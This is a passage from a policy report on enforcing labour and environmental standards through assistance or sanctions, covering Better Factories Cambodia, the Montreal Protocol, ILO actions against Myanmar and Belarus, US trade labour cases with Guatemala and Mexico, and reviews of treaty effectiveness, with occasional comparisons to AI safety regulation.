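If weekly pay had stayed the same, working 5.8 fewer hours would have raised hourly pay by only about 10%. The rest of the 41% increase comes from an estimated rise in weekly pay that may be due to chance. The hourly figure is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually require. Only 12 of the 57 factories had never been inspected when the study began, so the estimated effect of a first inspection depends mainly on those 12.

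The fall in overtime is statistically stronger, but it may not last. Overtime rose again by about a third of an hour each month. At that rate, about four of the 5.8 hours cut would return within a year, around when the next inspection was due.

Workers' productivity also rose by an estimated 26 to 31%, less than the estimated rise in hourly pay, so the labour cost of each garment may have gone up. Antolin and colleagues conclude that a factory can count on gaining from better conditions only if its customers pay more or order more. Most managers they surveyed saw no link between paying workers as promised and making a profit.

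The experiment measures the combined effect of inspections, advice and training, not the effect of inspections alone. Every factory gets inspections, but the programme's advice and training are optional. Better Work's *Harnessing Compliance to Improve Well-being and Productivity* (2020) reports that factories taking the full package improved more than the industry average, and those taking only inspections improved less. The advice and training may have caused the difference, or the managers who chose them may already have been keener to improve.

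### Union rights

In the data that Ang and colleagues used, monitors found that factories met about 98% of the requirements on unions. But *Monitoring in the Dark*, a critical 2013 report by the Stanford International Human Rights and Conflict Resolution Clinic and the Worker Rights Consortium, an American labour monitoring group, described violence and mass dismissals aimed at independent unions. It reported that employers had moved nearly all their workers onto temporary contracts and could refuse to renew the contract of anyone who organised. It also reported that real wages had fallen over the previous decade and that genuine collective bargaining hardly existed.

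Both accounts could be accurate. A monitor can check whether a manager interferes with a union on the day of the visit, but a factory checklist would not capture the government's control over union registration or its use of force against garment workers' protests in early 2014.

Some of the abuse inside factories probably also escaped the monitors. Human Rights Watch's *Better Factories Cambodia* recounts that managers coached workers on what to tell them. The monitors responded by arriving unannounced and counting a wait of more than 30 minutes at the gate as a refusal of entry. The Stanford clinic wanted them to interview workers away from the factory and to answer workers' complaints, which the programme had no formal procedure for doing. This fits Ma's finding that the ILO learns things from union complaints that governments leave out. More recently, three Cambodian labour groups argued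 that the programme still fails to report how employers obstruct unions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The European Union had more leverage over the government than the programme did. Cambodia could export to the EU duty-free because it was one of the world's poorest countries, and by the 2010s the EU had become a major market for its clothing. In 2020 the EU withdrew this benefit for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the bloc over concerns about human rights and democracy. The government still did not lift its ban on the main opposition party. Improving factory wages had helped it attract buyers, but free elections and independent unions threatened its power, and the lost trade was not enough to change its mind. Some exporters had to pay duty despite good inspection results.

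### The programme in 2026

Better Factories Cambodia became the model for Better Work, a programme of the ILO and the World Bank Group that by 2019 operated in eight other countries. The Stanford clinic had warned against copying the inspections without a replacement for the quota reward.

In Cambodia, the programme assessed 421 garment factories and 96 makers of bags and travel goods in 2025, and 247 factories completed a cycle of advice, according to Better Work's *Reports and Publications*. In June 2026 its advisory committee of government, employers and unions reported high compliance on child labour, forced labour and discrimination (Better Factories Cambodia, 2026). Safety remained a problem, and the committee urged the labour ministry to speed up a workplace safety law. It also backed a voluntary one-year trial of a new approach that gives factory managers more responsibility. The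 programme's current agreement runs until the end of 2027.

American trade policy now gives Cambodian factories much less reason to improve than it did in 1999. In April 2025 the United States proposed a 49% tariff on Cambodian goods, and in August it settled on 19%, according to Better Factories Cambodia's *Assessing the impact of tariff uncertainty in Cambodia*. The rate was the same for every factory, whatever its record. The industry has coped so far, with exports growing by 15.7% in 2025 to $15.5 billion, according to VietnamPlus' *Cambodia records 7,458 more enterprises in three years* (2026).

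### The Montreal Protocol: paying the extra cost

In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. These gases destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, wherever they are released. Rich countries used most of them, but demand for refrigerators was growing fast in China and India, and neither country would join the Montreal Protocol of 1987 without help to pay for alternatives. In 1990 governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to provide this help. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

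Industrialised countries pay into the fund, roughly in proportion to their UN dues. A committee of seven industrialised and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money, and neither group can outvote the other. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, the largest so far.

The fund pays the "agreed incremental cost" of complying, which means the cost that a company or government would not otherwise have had. Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year to make insulating foam. The replacement chemical is flammable, so the factory needs new machines and fire protection. The amounts below are invented, but the method follows the fund's rules.

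| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| New machines and fire protection | $750,000 |
| Minus the part that only increases the factory's output | −$150,000 |
| Plus extra running costs for the first six months | +$70,000 |
| Minus savings on chemicals over the same period | −$20,000 |
| Grant | $650,000 |

The committee then divides the grant by the kilograms of CFCs the project eliminates. Here, $650,000 for 50,000 kilograms comes to $13 per kilogram. This project would pass, because the limit the committee set in 1995 for household refrigerators was $13.76 per kilogram. If the net cost had been $800,000, the grant would have been capped at $688,000, and the owner would have had to find cheaper machines or pay the difference. The fund pays less if a company from a rich country owns part of the factory. It also makes the owner destroy the old equipment, which would otherwise end up in another factory.

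Later the fund made agreements with whole countries. It paid them in instalments as their use of the chemicals fell, and could reduce a payment if a country exceeded its agreed limit. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC production in stages by 2010. The fund also pays for small ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries, which collect data, issue import licences and train customs officers. These offices met the need for technical help that experts had identified in the protocol's early years.

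An AI agreement could copy this method for the direct cost of a safety test, but any committee would find it hard to agree on the value of time lost to a rival.

### Extra time and limits on trade

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person also got more time. Industrialised countries had to give up CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it in 2010, with narrow exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

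The delay let factories replace machines as they wore out, but it also left a legal supply of CFCs in some countries after others had banned them. Smugglers brought large quantities into the United States and Europe in the 1990s. In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for imports and exports, so that customs officers could compare what one country sent with what another received.

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. From 1990, members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell CFCs to non-members. They restricted trade in products containing CFCs too, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these limits by proving that it met the same standards as members. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer suppliers and customers, which gave them a stronger reason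 to join.

South Korea made CFCs and exported cars and refrigerators. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 and never took money from the protocol's fund for its factories. Taiwan could not join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the protocol's timetable to protect its exports.

### When a country falls behind

A government that misses a target normally has to explain itself to a committee of ten member countries. The committee asks for a plan with yearly limits, and the fund or another donor may pay for part of it. If the country still falls short, the other members can stop supplying it with the chemical. Most cases end long before that step, as in Tallberg's management-enforcement ladder.

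Russia was the hardest case. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop making CFCs by 1996. Its economy had collapsed, and as an industrialised country it could not get money from the Multilateral Fund. The members restricted its CFC exports, and Russia objected. They also supported aid from a separate fund, the Global Environment Facility, which released the money as Russia made progress. Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, nearly five years late, after the facility and a group of governments had paid for the change.

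### What has happened to the ozone layer

All 198 possible members have joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have cut their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99%. Scientists working for the UN's environment and weather agencies estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2025 the Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, though its size in a single year depends heavily on the weather.

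In 2016 the members extended the protocol to HFCs, which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but do warm the climate. They used the same combination of money, later deadlines for developing countries and eventual limits on trade with non-members. More than 160 countries have accepted this amendment.

There has been one serious breach of the ban on CFCs. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used in foam. In 2018, scientists measuring the air at remote stations found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. A second team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid for the closure of CFC production. China inspected foam makers and shut down illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back.

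The fund's money had closed the factories that officials knew about but could not stop someone from building a new one. The breach was also missing from national reports. Scientists found it because the gas spreads around the world and anyone with the right instruments can measure it, whereas a company that secretly runs a dangerous AI model leaves no such trace.

### How much did each part contribute?

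In Cambodia, the trade reward was probably the main reason the inspections started. The government had tolerated bad conditions for years, and within about two years of the agreement it was forcing its exporters to accept foreign-run inspections. The reward mattered less later, since the government and manufacturers chose to continue the programme without it. By then they had buyers who wanted the inspections and could move their orders elsewhere.

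The evidence on inspection is better. The slowdown after November 2006 suggests that naming factories sped up improvement, and the experiment suggests that a visit reduces overtime for at least some months. Neither result shows what inspection would achieve in a country where export licences do not depend on it. Donors spent little on advice compared with the value of the trade, and the factories that took the advice had chosen to. To separate the effect of the reward from the rest, researchers would have needed a similar country that received larger quotas without conditions, or one that accepted the same inspections without a reward. They had neither while the reward existed.

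With ozone, the money appears to have mattered most for countries that could not or would not pay for the change themselves. China and India joined after the fund was agreed, and Russia, which could not use it, closed its plants only when other donors paid. The trade limits seem to have been enough for richer exporters such as South Korea and Taiwan. But these are only a few cases, and other factors complicate each of them. India and China faced the trade limits as well as the offer of money, and Russia's government had many other problems besides CFCs.

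Researchers also cannot compare members with non-members, because every country joined. Most developing countries received the money, the extra time and the threat to their trade within a few years of one another. Over the same period, chemical companies brought substitutes to market, some of them cheaper than expected in 1987. These substitutes let each grant pay for more and reduced the gain from cheating, which made both the assistance and the trade limits look more successful. If the substitutes had been poor or very expensive, the same fund and trade rules might have achieved much less.

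## Imposing sanctions for labour violations

In some labour cases, governments have relied mainly on penalties, unlike under the ozone treaty. The ILO's constitution has allowed action against offending governments since 1919, but the organisation first used this power in 2000. The United States has also tried to enforce labour standards through trade agreements, unsuccessfully against Guatemala and with better results in Mexico.

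### The sanctions clause of 1919

The ILO's first constitution, part of the Treaty of Versailles, set out how members could punish a government that broke a convention it had ratified. Another government that had ratified the convention, or a delegate to the Conference, could complain. A three-person commission would then investigate and report what the government should do and by when. It could also name "measures of an economic character" that other governments would be justified in taking. The accused government could appeal to an international court. If it lost and still did nothing, any other member could take the measures that the commission or the court had named. Members had to lift the measures once the government complied.

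An independent body would choose the penalty, which made it harder for a government to use a labour complaint as an excuse to protect its own industries. But the treaty did not oblige anyone to impose the penalty.

Charnovitz (2019), in *The Lost History of the ILO's Trade Sanctions*, describes these measures as trade sanctions and says recent scholars have largely overlooked them. The treaty does not mention trade, which may help explain why historians disagree about what the founders intended. Charnovitz traces the decline of the sanctions to 1919, the year the ILO was founded.

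Several features of the early ILO made the clause hard to use. A government that accused another risked a complaint about its own factories. Frequent punishment would also have discouraged governments from ratifying conventions. The United States did not join until 1934, so any earlier boycott would have left out one of the world's largest markets. From 1926 the Committee of Experts offered a milder way to raise a problem. The ILO did not appoint its first commission until 1961, after Ghana complained about forced labour in Portugal's African colonies.

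Members had already changed the clause in 1946, when they removed the reference to economic measures and adopted what is now Article 33. Article 33 lets the Governing Body recommend to the Conference whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance. The new wording allows many more kinds of action, including diplomatic ones, but an independent commission no longer chooses the penalty.

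### From complaint to resolution

Bueno and Landau (2026), in *Enforcing Workers' Rights against State and Corporate Actors in International Law*, describe the modern procedure, which takes several years:

1. A government that has ratified the same convention, or a Conference delegate, files a complaint. The Governing Body can also open a case itself.
2. The Governing Body decides whether to appoint a Commission of Inquiry, which has three independent members.
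3. The commission investigates and makes recommendations.
4. The government can accept the recommendations or take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.
5. If it does neither, or accepts the recommendations and ignores them, the Governing Body can propose measures to the Conference.
6. The Conference decides whether to adopt them in a resolution, and each member then decides how to respond.

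The last step is the weakest, because members can vote for a resolution and then carry on trading as before.

### Myanmar in 2000

Myanmar (Burma) ratified the ILO's main convention on forced labour in 1955. In 1996 worker delegates complained that the country's military government was breaking the convention. The government refused to let the ILO's Commission of Inquiry into the country, so the commission interviewed refugees and other witnesses in neighbouring countries. It reported in 1998 that soldiers and officials were forcing villagers to carry army supplies, build roads and railways, and work on farms. It told the government to change the colonial-era laws that allowed forced labour, end the practice and prosecute those responsible.

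The government missed the May 1999 deadline, so the Conference barred Myanmar from most ILO meetings and from all ILO assistance except help in ending forced labour. In June 2000 the Conference voted 257 to 41 to invoke Article 33 for the first time. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure they did not help to prolong forced labour. It gave Myanmar's government until the end of November to avoid these measures. The government made forced labour a crime in October, but the Governing Body judged this inadequate and let the measures take effect.

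Few governments did much in response. The underwear maker Triumph closed its factory in Myanmar in 2002 after a campaign by unions and activists. The French oil company Total stayed, and gas exports to Thailand kept earning the generals foreign currency. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003 under a law that cited the ILO resolution, but the immediate cause was an attack on the convoy of Aung San Suu Kyi, the opposition leader.

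The government made concessions slowly. It let the ILO station an official in the country in 2002, and in 2007 agreed that people could complain to that official about forced labour without being punished. Some complaints led the army to release children it had recruited. A new law replaced the colonial ones in 2012, and the ILO lifted its restrictions that year and the next. Forced labour had become less common by then but had not ended.

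Article 33 probably helped secure the resident official and the complaints procedure, because the ILO had asked for this kind of access and the generals gave other critics little of it. Charnovitz also says the ILO's work on Myanmar in the late 1990s succeeded in reviving its compliance process. The resolution's role in the wider decline in forced labour is much less clear. The European Union had withdrawn Myanmar's tariff preferences over forced labour in 1997, and the United States had banned new American investment the same year. The military also began a managed political opening in 2011, partly because it wanted to depend less on China.

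The American import ban harmed people who had no say in it. Clothing factories closed, and tens of thousands of workers, most of them young women, lost their jobs.

### Belarus in 2023

Worker delegates complained about Belarus in 2003, and a Commission of Inquiry found the following year that the government was interfering with independent unions. The EU withdrew the country's tariff preferences in 2007 because the government had not followed the commission's recommendations, but the government still kept its controls on the unions.

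Conditions in Belarus became much worse after the disputed presidential election of 2020, when workers went on strike and the authorities arrested union leaders. In 2022 the Supreme Court dissolved the main independent union federation. The Conference invoked Article 33 in June 2023, asking members to review their relations with the government and not to send back union activists who had fled the country.

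The resolution came too late to add much pressure. The EU and the United States had already imposed heavier sanctions over the election, the forced landing of a passenger plane in 2021 and Belarus's support for the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Many Western companies had left, and Belarus was relying more on trade with Russia.

In September 2025, after the United States agreed to lift sanctions on the Belarusian national airline, Belarus freed 52 prisoners, including Aliaksandr Yarashuk, who had led the dissolved federation. The specific American offer therefore seems to explain the release better than a general ILO resolution from two years before. The independent unions remained banned.

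### Myanmar again in 2025

The military overthrew Myanmar's elected government in February 2021 and began arresting union leaders. A second Commission of Inquiry reported in August 2023. According to IndustriALL (2025), an international union federation, the commission called for an end to violence against union leaders, the release of detained unionists, and an end to the military's use of forced and child labour.

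The military ignored these demands, and the Conference invoked Article 33 in June 2025. The resolution was more specific than the one in 2000 and urged members to stop supplying the military with weapons, jet fuel and finance, according to Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025). The US-ASEAN Business Council reported that the Conference adopted it by consensus, although China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected. China and Russia were the military's main arms suppliers.

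Eleven Media's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025) reported that Myanmar's labour ministry called the resolution politically motivated and predicted that it would not affect any businesses. The large clothing companies H&M and Inditex had already announced in 2023 that they would stop buying from Myanmar. By contrast, the United States lifted sanctions on several companies and individuals linked to the military in July 2025.

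There is little sign of compliance so far. At the Conference in June 2026 an Indonesian worker delegate described continuing forced labour and forced recruitment, according to JPNN's *William Yani Ungkap Praktik Kerja Paksa Myanmar di Sidang ILO Jenewa*. The Burmese news organisation DVB (2026) reported that on 3 December, 191 civil society groups were still calling for a ban on selling jet fuel to Myanmar.

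This is a poor record, but the ILO uses Article 33 only against the most stubborn governments, after everything else has failed. In both Myanmar and Belarus, control over workers also helped the government stay in power. Few trade penalties could outweigh that, especially when a powerful neighbour kept trading with them. The prospect of an inquiry may have more effect on governments with less to lose by complying. Qatar, for instance, accepted an assistance programme while worker delegates were asking for a commission of inquiry.

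### The case against Guatemala

A trade agreement can specify a penalty in advance, so enforcement need not depend on how each ILO member reacts. The United States tested this with Guatemala under a 2004 agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) recounts that the main American union federation and six Guatemalan worker organisations petitioned the US government in April 2008, arguing that Guatemala was failing to enforce its own labour laws.

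The two governments agreed on an 18-point enforcement plan in 2013. The United States decided that Guatemala had not done enough and resumed the case in 2014. An arbitration panel rejected the case in June 2017, nine years after the petition.

Under the agreement, the United States had to prove that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws effectively, that the failure was sustained or recurring, and that it affected trade between the parties. The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to make employers at eight workplaces obey court orders protecting 74 workers. But it interpreted the trade condition as requiring that the failure give an employer some competitive advantage. It found enough evidence of this for only one employer, which did not amount to a recurring failure.

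Proving such an advantage would normally require evidence about costs and competitors, much of which only the companies have. A regulator would face a similar problem if an AI law required it to prove that a developer had gained commercially by skipping a safety test. Proving that the developer had skipped the test would be much easier.

Even if the United States had won, the penalty would have been modest. The agreement capped the fine at about $15 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the money would normally have paid for better labour enforcement in Guatemala. Because the United States never imposed a fine, the case is better evidence about the drafting of the agreement than about the effect of sanctions.

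### Penalties for one workplace

American negotiators tried to avoid these problems in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in July 2020. Its rapid response procedure deals with one workplace at a time.

| | Central American agreement | USMCA rapid response procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A government | One factory, mine or other workplace |
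| Main thing to prove | Repeated failure to enforce labour law, affecting trade | Denial of workers' rights to organise or bargain |
| Link to trade | The failure must give an employer an advantage | The workplace must export or compete with traded goods or services |
| Final penalty | A fine on the government | Higher tariffs, other penalties or, after repeated violations, refusal of the goods |

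The procedure supports a reform that Mexico had already begun. Many Mexican employers used to sign contracts with unions that their workers had not chosen and sometimes did not know existed. A 2019 law gave workers a secret vote on their union and their contract, and Mexico created new labour courts and an independent body to register unions.

Anyone can petition the US government about a workplace. American officials have 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence to ask Mexico to review the case. Mexico has ten days to agree to the review and 45 days from the request to finish it. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments try to agree on a remedy. If they can't, the United States can ask for a panel of labour experts.

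As soon as the United States makes the request, it can pressure the company by suspending the final calculation of customs duty on the workplace's goods. The goods still enter the country, but importers do not know whether they will owe more duty later.

Suppose a Mexican factory exports goods worth $100 million a year to the United States, and the ordinary tariff on them is 2.5%. Losing tariff-free treatment would cost $2.5 million a year, probably far more than reinstating a dozen workers with back pay. In July 2026, the United States put an extra 10% tariff on many Mexican goods that do not qualify under the USMCA, which would raise the yearly cost to $12.5 million if it applied to the factory's goods. A manager who wants to keep out an independent union may still resist, because the union could raise wages for years.

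### What the Mexican cases have achieved

The United States made its 54th request on 19 November 2026, about a maker of plastic goods and Christmas decorations in Chihuahua, according to El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026). The pace has increased, and Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) counted 14 new cases between January and late October, with roughly half of all cases involving the car industry.

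At a General Motors plant in Silao with 6,500 employees, the procedure helped workers get a fair vote on their contract. They then formed an independent union, which negotiated an 8.5% wage increase. Brookings reports that by September 2024, cases in the car industry had led to eight major agreements covering 21,348 workers. Wages under these agreements rose by an average of 8.5%, while inflation was 5.5%. Not all of that gain is due to the procedure, because Mexico was also raising its minimum wage quickly and other wages were growing.

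The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) covers the first five years of cases. The group campaigns for a stronger procedure, but its findings are mixed. In nearly two-thirds of the concluded cases, workers who had lost their jobs over union activity got them back. But most new cases since 2023 have not produced a new union or a new contract. By Brookings' count, workers gained a union or a new or revised contract in 11 of 32 concluded cases.

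Reinstating a worker is easier than making an employer bargain. Many companies have promised to stay neutral in union votes and trained their staff in union rights. At Atento Servicios, a call centre, similar measures did not last, and a panel found in August 2025 that the company was still denying workers' rights. At VU, a manufacturer already close to bankruptcy, workers formally won their rights after two petitions, but the company closed the factory instead of bargaining.

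Not all the cases are quick, either. ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker kept by an association of trade specialists, gives about 75 days as the typical time from petition to resolution. But a case about a car-parts factory in Ciudad Juárez took nearly two years to close, mostly because the governments were waiting to see the remedy carried out. Three others, including one at the tyre maker Pirelli, still had no public result after the United States asked for panels in December 2024.

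Only three panels had made decisions by October 2026. The United States lost the first, over a mine at San Martín, in April 2024 because the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction. The United States won the Atento case and, in March 2026, a case about a gold mine. Most companies settle long before a panel meets, as most governments do in the EU.

The US government estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, less than 1% of Mexico's more than five million manufacturing workers. Others may have gained because their employers feared a case. For example, an independent union succeeded at a 3M factory without using the procedure. Nobody has measured how common this is, and Brookings finds no effect on wages across the Mexican economy.

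Workers are also more likely to file petitions where an independent union is already organising, and some of those unions might have won anyway. The best evidence that the threat of sanctions works is that companies have often reinstated workers within months of a request, after previously refusing to.

In July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA for another 16 years. The agreement remains in force, and the three governments must review it every year until it expires in 2036, unless they agree to extend it. American negotiators expect to leave the hardest labour questions for 2027. The procedure still operates, and the United States made at least six new requests between late September and 19 November.

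Mexico has become less willing to accept American claims. Its government has asked for more evidence and wants the United States to use the procedure only as a last resort. It has also cut the budgets of its new labour institutions. A foreign threat can get a particular worker reinstated, but Mexico needs its own courts and inspectors to protect the millions who will never file a petition in Washington.

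### Bangladesh: a threat that put children out of work

In 1992 US Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban imports made by children under 15. The United States was the largest single market for Bangladesh's clothing factories, which employed tens of thousands of children. The bill never became law, but factory owners began dismissing children to protect their exports.

UNICEF later estimated that the owners had dismissed about 50,000 children, roughly three-quarters of those in the industry. Its staff could trace only some of them, who had gone on to break stones, sell goods in the street or work as prostitutes. Nobody therefore knows how many children ended up worse off, but few had a school to attend, and their families still needed the money.

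The bill gave factory owners a strong reason to dismiss children, since this was the easiest way to avoid the penalty, but no reason to care what happened to the children next. A law that fined AI developers for every safety incident they reported could similarly encourage them to report fewer incidents.

In July 1995 the factory owners' association signed an agreement with the ILO and UNICEF. Under it, factories would hire no more children under 14, and would dismiss those already working only when a school place was ready for them. Each child who went to school would receive 300 taka a month, then about $7, and factories would offer the child's job to an adult relative if possible. ILO monitors visited the factories and checked attendance at the schools.

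A survey found about 10,500 children still in the factories, and more than 8,000 of them eventually went to the new schools. The monthly payment was less than many of the children had earned, so some families still lost income. Within a few years, the monitors found child workers in only a small share of factories.

The agreement came too late for most of the children who had already lost their jobs. Still, the owners might not have signed it if American campaigners had not been preparing a boycott in 1995 that threatened their exports. The schools and payments gave the children an alternative to work, but many fewer children would have needed this help if it had been ready before the threat.

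### Who decides what a standard means?

The Harkin bill and the Mexican procedure both rely on American enforcement. Menashe sees a danger in leaving enforcement to outsiders. If American officials, European courts and clothing brands each enforce a different version of a labour standard, a government can't be sure that its competitors face the same rule.

Menashe argues that this danger is shrinking. Companies, UN bodies, governments and courts increasingly judge behaviour against ILO standards, even when no law requires them to, so the ILO can influence penalties that it has no power to impose. These organisations want a benchmark that others will also accept, and a code of conduct that ignored the ILO would have less credibility with investors and customers.

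A dispute between the EU and South Korea supports this argument. In January 2021 a panel under their trade agreement relied heavily on ILO principles and found that parts of Korea's union law broke its commitments. Unlike the Guatemala panel, it did not require proof that the breach affected trade. The agreement provided for no trade sanctions, yet Korea ratified three core ILO conventions three months later. The Korean government already wanted to ratify them, so the ruling probably did more to strengthen the government's position at home than to change its mind.

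Enforcers can apply the same standard differently. LeClercq (2023) argues in *Rights-Based Sanctions Procedures* that many labour rights cannot be separated from the consultation that produces them. The ILO's minimum wage convention, for example, requires each government to consult employers and workers before it sets the figure. An American official who decides privately what a foreign factory owes its workers skips that consultation, even if the decision seems fair.

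LeClercq compares the US trade office with the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions. Both can investigate and impose penalties without a public hearing, and the people affected have little chance to challenge them in court. She accepts that the early Mexican cases helped workers, but warns that the Treasury's sanctions have often harmed the people they were meant to protect.

Her concern applies less to Mexico than to many other places. Mexican workers and unions file the petitions, Mexico investigates the claims itself, and the test is whether an employer denied rights that Mexican law protects. But the United States still chooses which cases to take. According to the American Economic Liberties Project, the US government received 56 petitions in the first five years, began 37 cases and did not publish its reasons for rejecting the others. A petition about an American workplace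 can succeed only if the American labour board has already made an enforceable order against that workplace, and every case so far has been about Mexico.

American interests can also influence how the government presents a case. When it asked Mexico to investigate a Yokohama tyre factory in September 2026, its announcement mentioned that the company had recently closed a plant in Virginia, cutting nearly 600 jobs. The closure is irrelevant to whether the Mexican factory broke union law, though the workers' complaint may be entirely justified.

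The American tariffs of July 2026 are a stronger example of what worries LeClercq. The United States put tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 economies that it judged had failed to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce a ban. The ILO's forced labour conventions require governments to end forced labour in their own territory but do not require import bans. The tariffs also took effect as soon as a temporary American import surcharge expired, which suggests that forced labour was not the only motive.

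The pressure did change some laws. The US trade office counted 12 more economies that had adopted such bans by July 2026, and attributed this partly to its own trade policy. In September it invited officials from more than 50 trading partners to a training session on enforcing the bans. It is too early to tell whether the new bans will reduce forced labour.

LeClercq proposes that international organisations such as the ILO create bodies that can give binding instructions to the states that enforce their rules. This would restore part of the 1919 design, in which an independent commission chose the penalty. The United States would probably refuse, since it would lose control over its tariffs. It could more easily publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each petition, and consult the workers before agreeing on a remedy with their employer.

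## Judging whether assistance or sanctions worked

The US trade office counted 12 more economies with bans on goods made with forced labour, but that figure measures laws rather than their effects. The number of inspectors a donor has trained is an even less direct measure of the result the donor wants.

Evaluators can measure a programme at four levels: activity, formal steps, compliance and effect. Suppose a donor trains another government's officials to test AI models. The number of officials who finish the course measures activity. A law that requires testing before release is a formal step, and developers comply if they then run the tests. The effect is only the testing that would not have happened without the programme.

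The later levels cost more to measure, so many reports stop before the effect, as most evaluations of the ILO's child labour programme did.

### How the choice of countries distorts results

Donors tend to choose governments that want to improve, while sanctions tend to target the worst offenders. In this invented example, a donor helps ten willing countries, and a group of importing countries penalises ten unwilling ones. The figures are the average share of workplaces that meet a safety rule.

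| | Before | After | After, if nobody had acted | Apparent gain | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willing countries, with assistance | 60% | 80% | 75% | 20 points | 5 points |
| Worst offenders, with sanctions | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0 points | 10 points |

Sanctions had twice the effect of assistance, although a before-and-after comparison makes assistance look like a success and sanctions look useless. The willing countries were already improving and would have gained 15 points without help, so assistance added 5. The worst offenders were declining, and sanctions prevented a fall of 10 points.

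Nobody can observe what would have happened if nobody had acted, so evaluators have to estimate it. A common method, called difference-in-differences, uses similar countries that received no help:

effect = change in assisted countries − change in similar countries without assistance

If the similar countries rose from 60% to 75%, the estimated effect is 20 − 15 = 5 points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. An evaluator can partly check this by seeing whether the two groups moved in parallel before the programme began.

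The bias can also run the other way, since a donor that picks the weakest ministries may make good assistance look useless. Sanctions that follow an unusually bad year may look effective because the next year would have been better anyway. A study of imposed sanctions also leaves out the threats that worked, because a government that gives in to a threat never faces the sanction. Studies of treaties face the problem that Downs and colleagues raised, which is that states may mostly agree to do what they already intended to do.

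### The largest review of treaties

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to combine all the quantitative research on whether treaties work. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies. The 82 studies that were of higher quality and gave enough detail to pool covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured outcomes as different as torture, trade and pollution. To combine them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A Z-statistic also grows with the amount of data, so a small effect in a large dataset can score as high as a large effect in a small one. The pooled results are therefore better evidence about whether treaties had any effect than about how large that effect was.

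Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harm, including more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, had one of the largest benefits, a reduction in child labour. The convention itself seems unlikely to have caused more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them.

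Even the good result for trade should be treated with some caution. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on how the WTO and its predecessor affected trade. The estimates varied widely in size and statistical significance, and some had opposite signs.

### What the review can say about enforcement

The review also compared treaties by four design features: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures and enforcement. In fields other than trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in those fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

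The evidence for that advice is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, these are the numbers of treaties with enforcement:

| Subject | Treaties in the review | With enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the result therefore rests on two environmental treaties. Even if several studies examined each one, they cannot show how enforcement would work in a third. The two may also have differed from the other 31 in ways unrelated to penalties. The review had no human rights treaty with enforcement to examine, although human rights is the field closest to labour standards.

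Enforcement was common in trade and finance treaties, but Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these treaties worked with or without it. One reason may be that a country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty does not mention penalties. A government that mistreats its own workers does not face the same automatic response.

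Assistance was not among the four features, so the review cannot show whether penalties work better than assistance. If a treaty had both grants and trade penalties, as the Montreal Protocol does, the review would record only the penalties.

The review offers little guidance on listing because its definition of enforcement excludes banks' reactions to the FATF's grey list. In the results, enforcement means a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. The research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties.

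### Did the negotiations matter more than the law?

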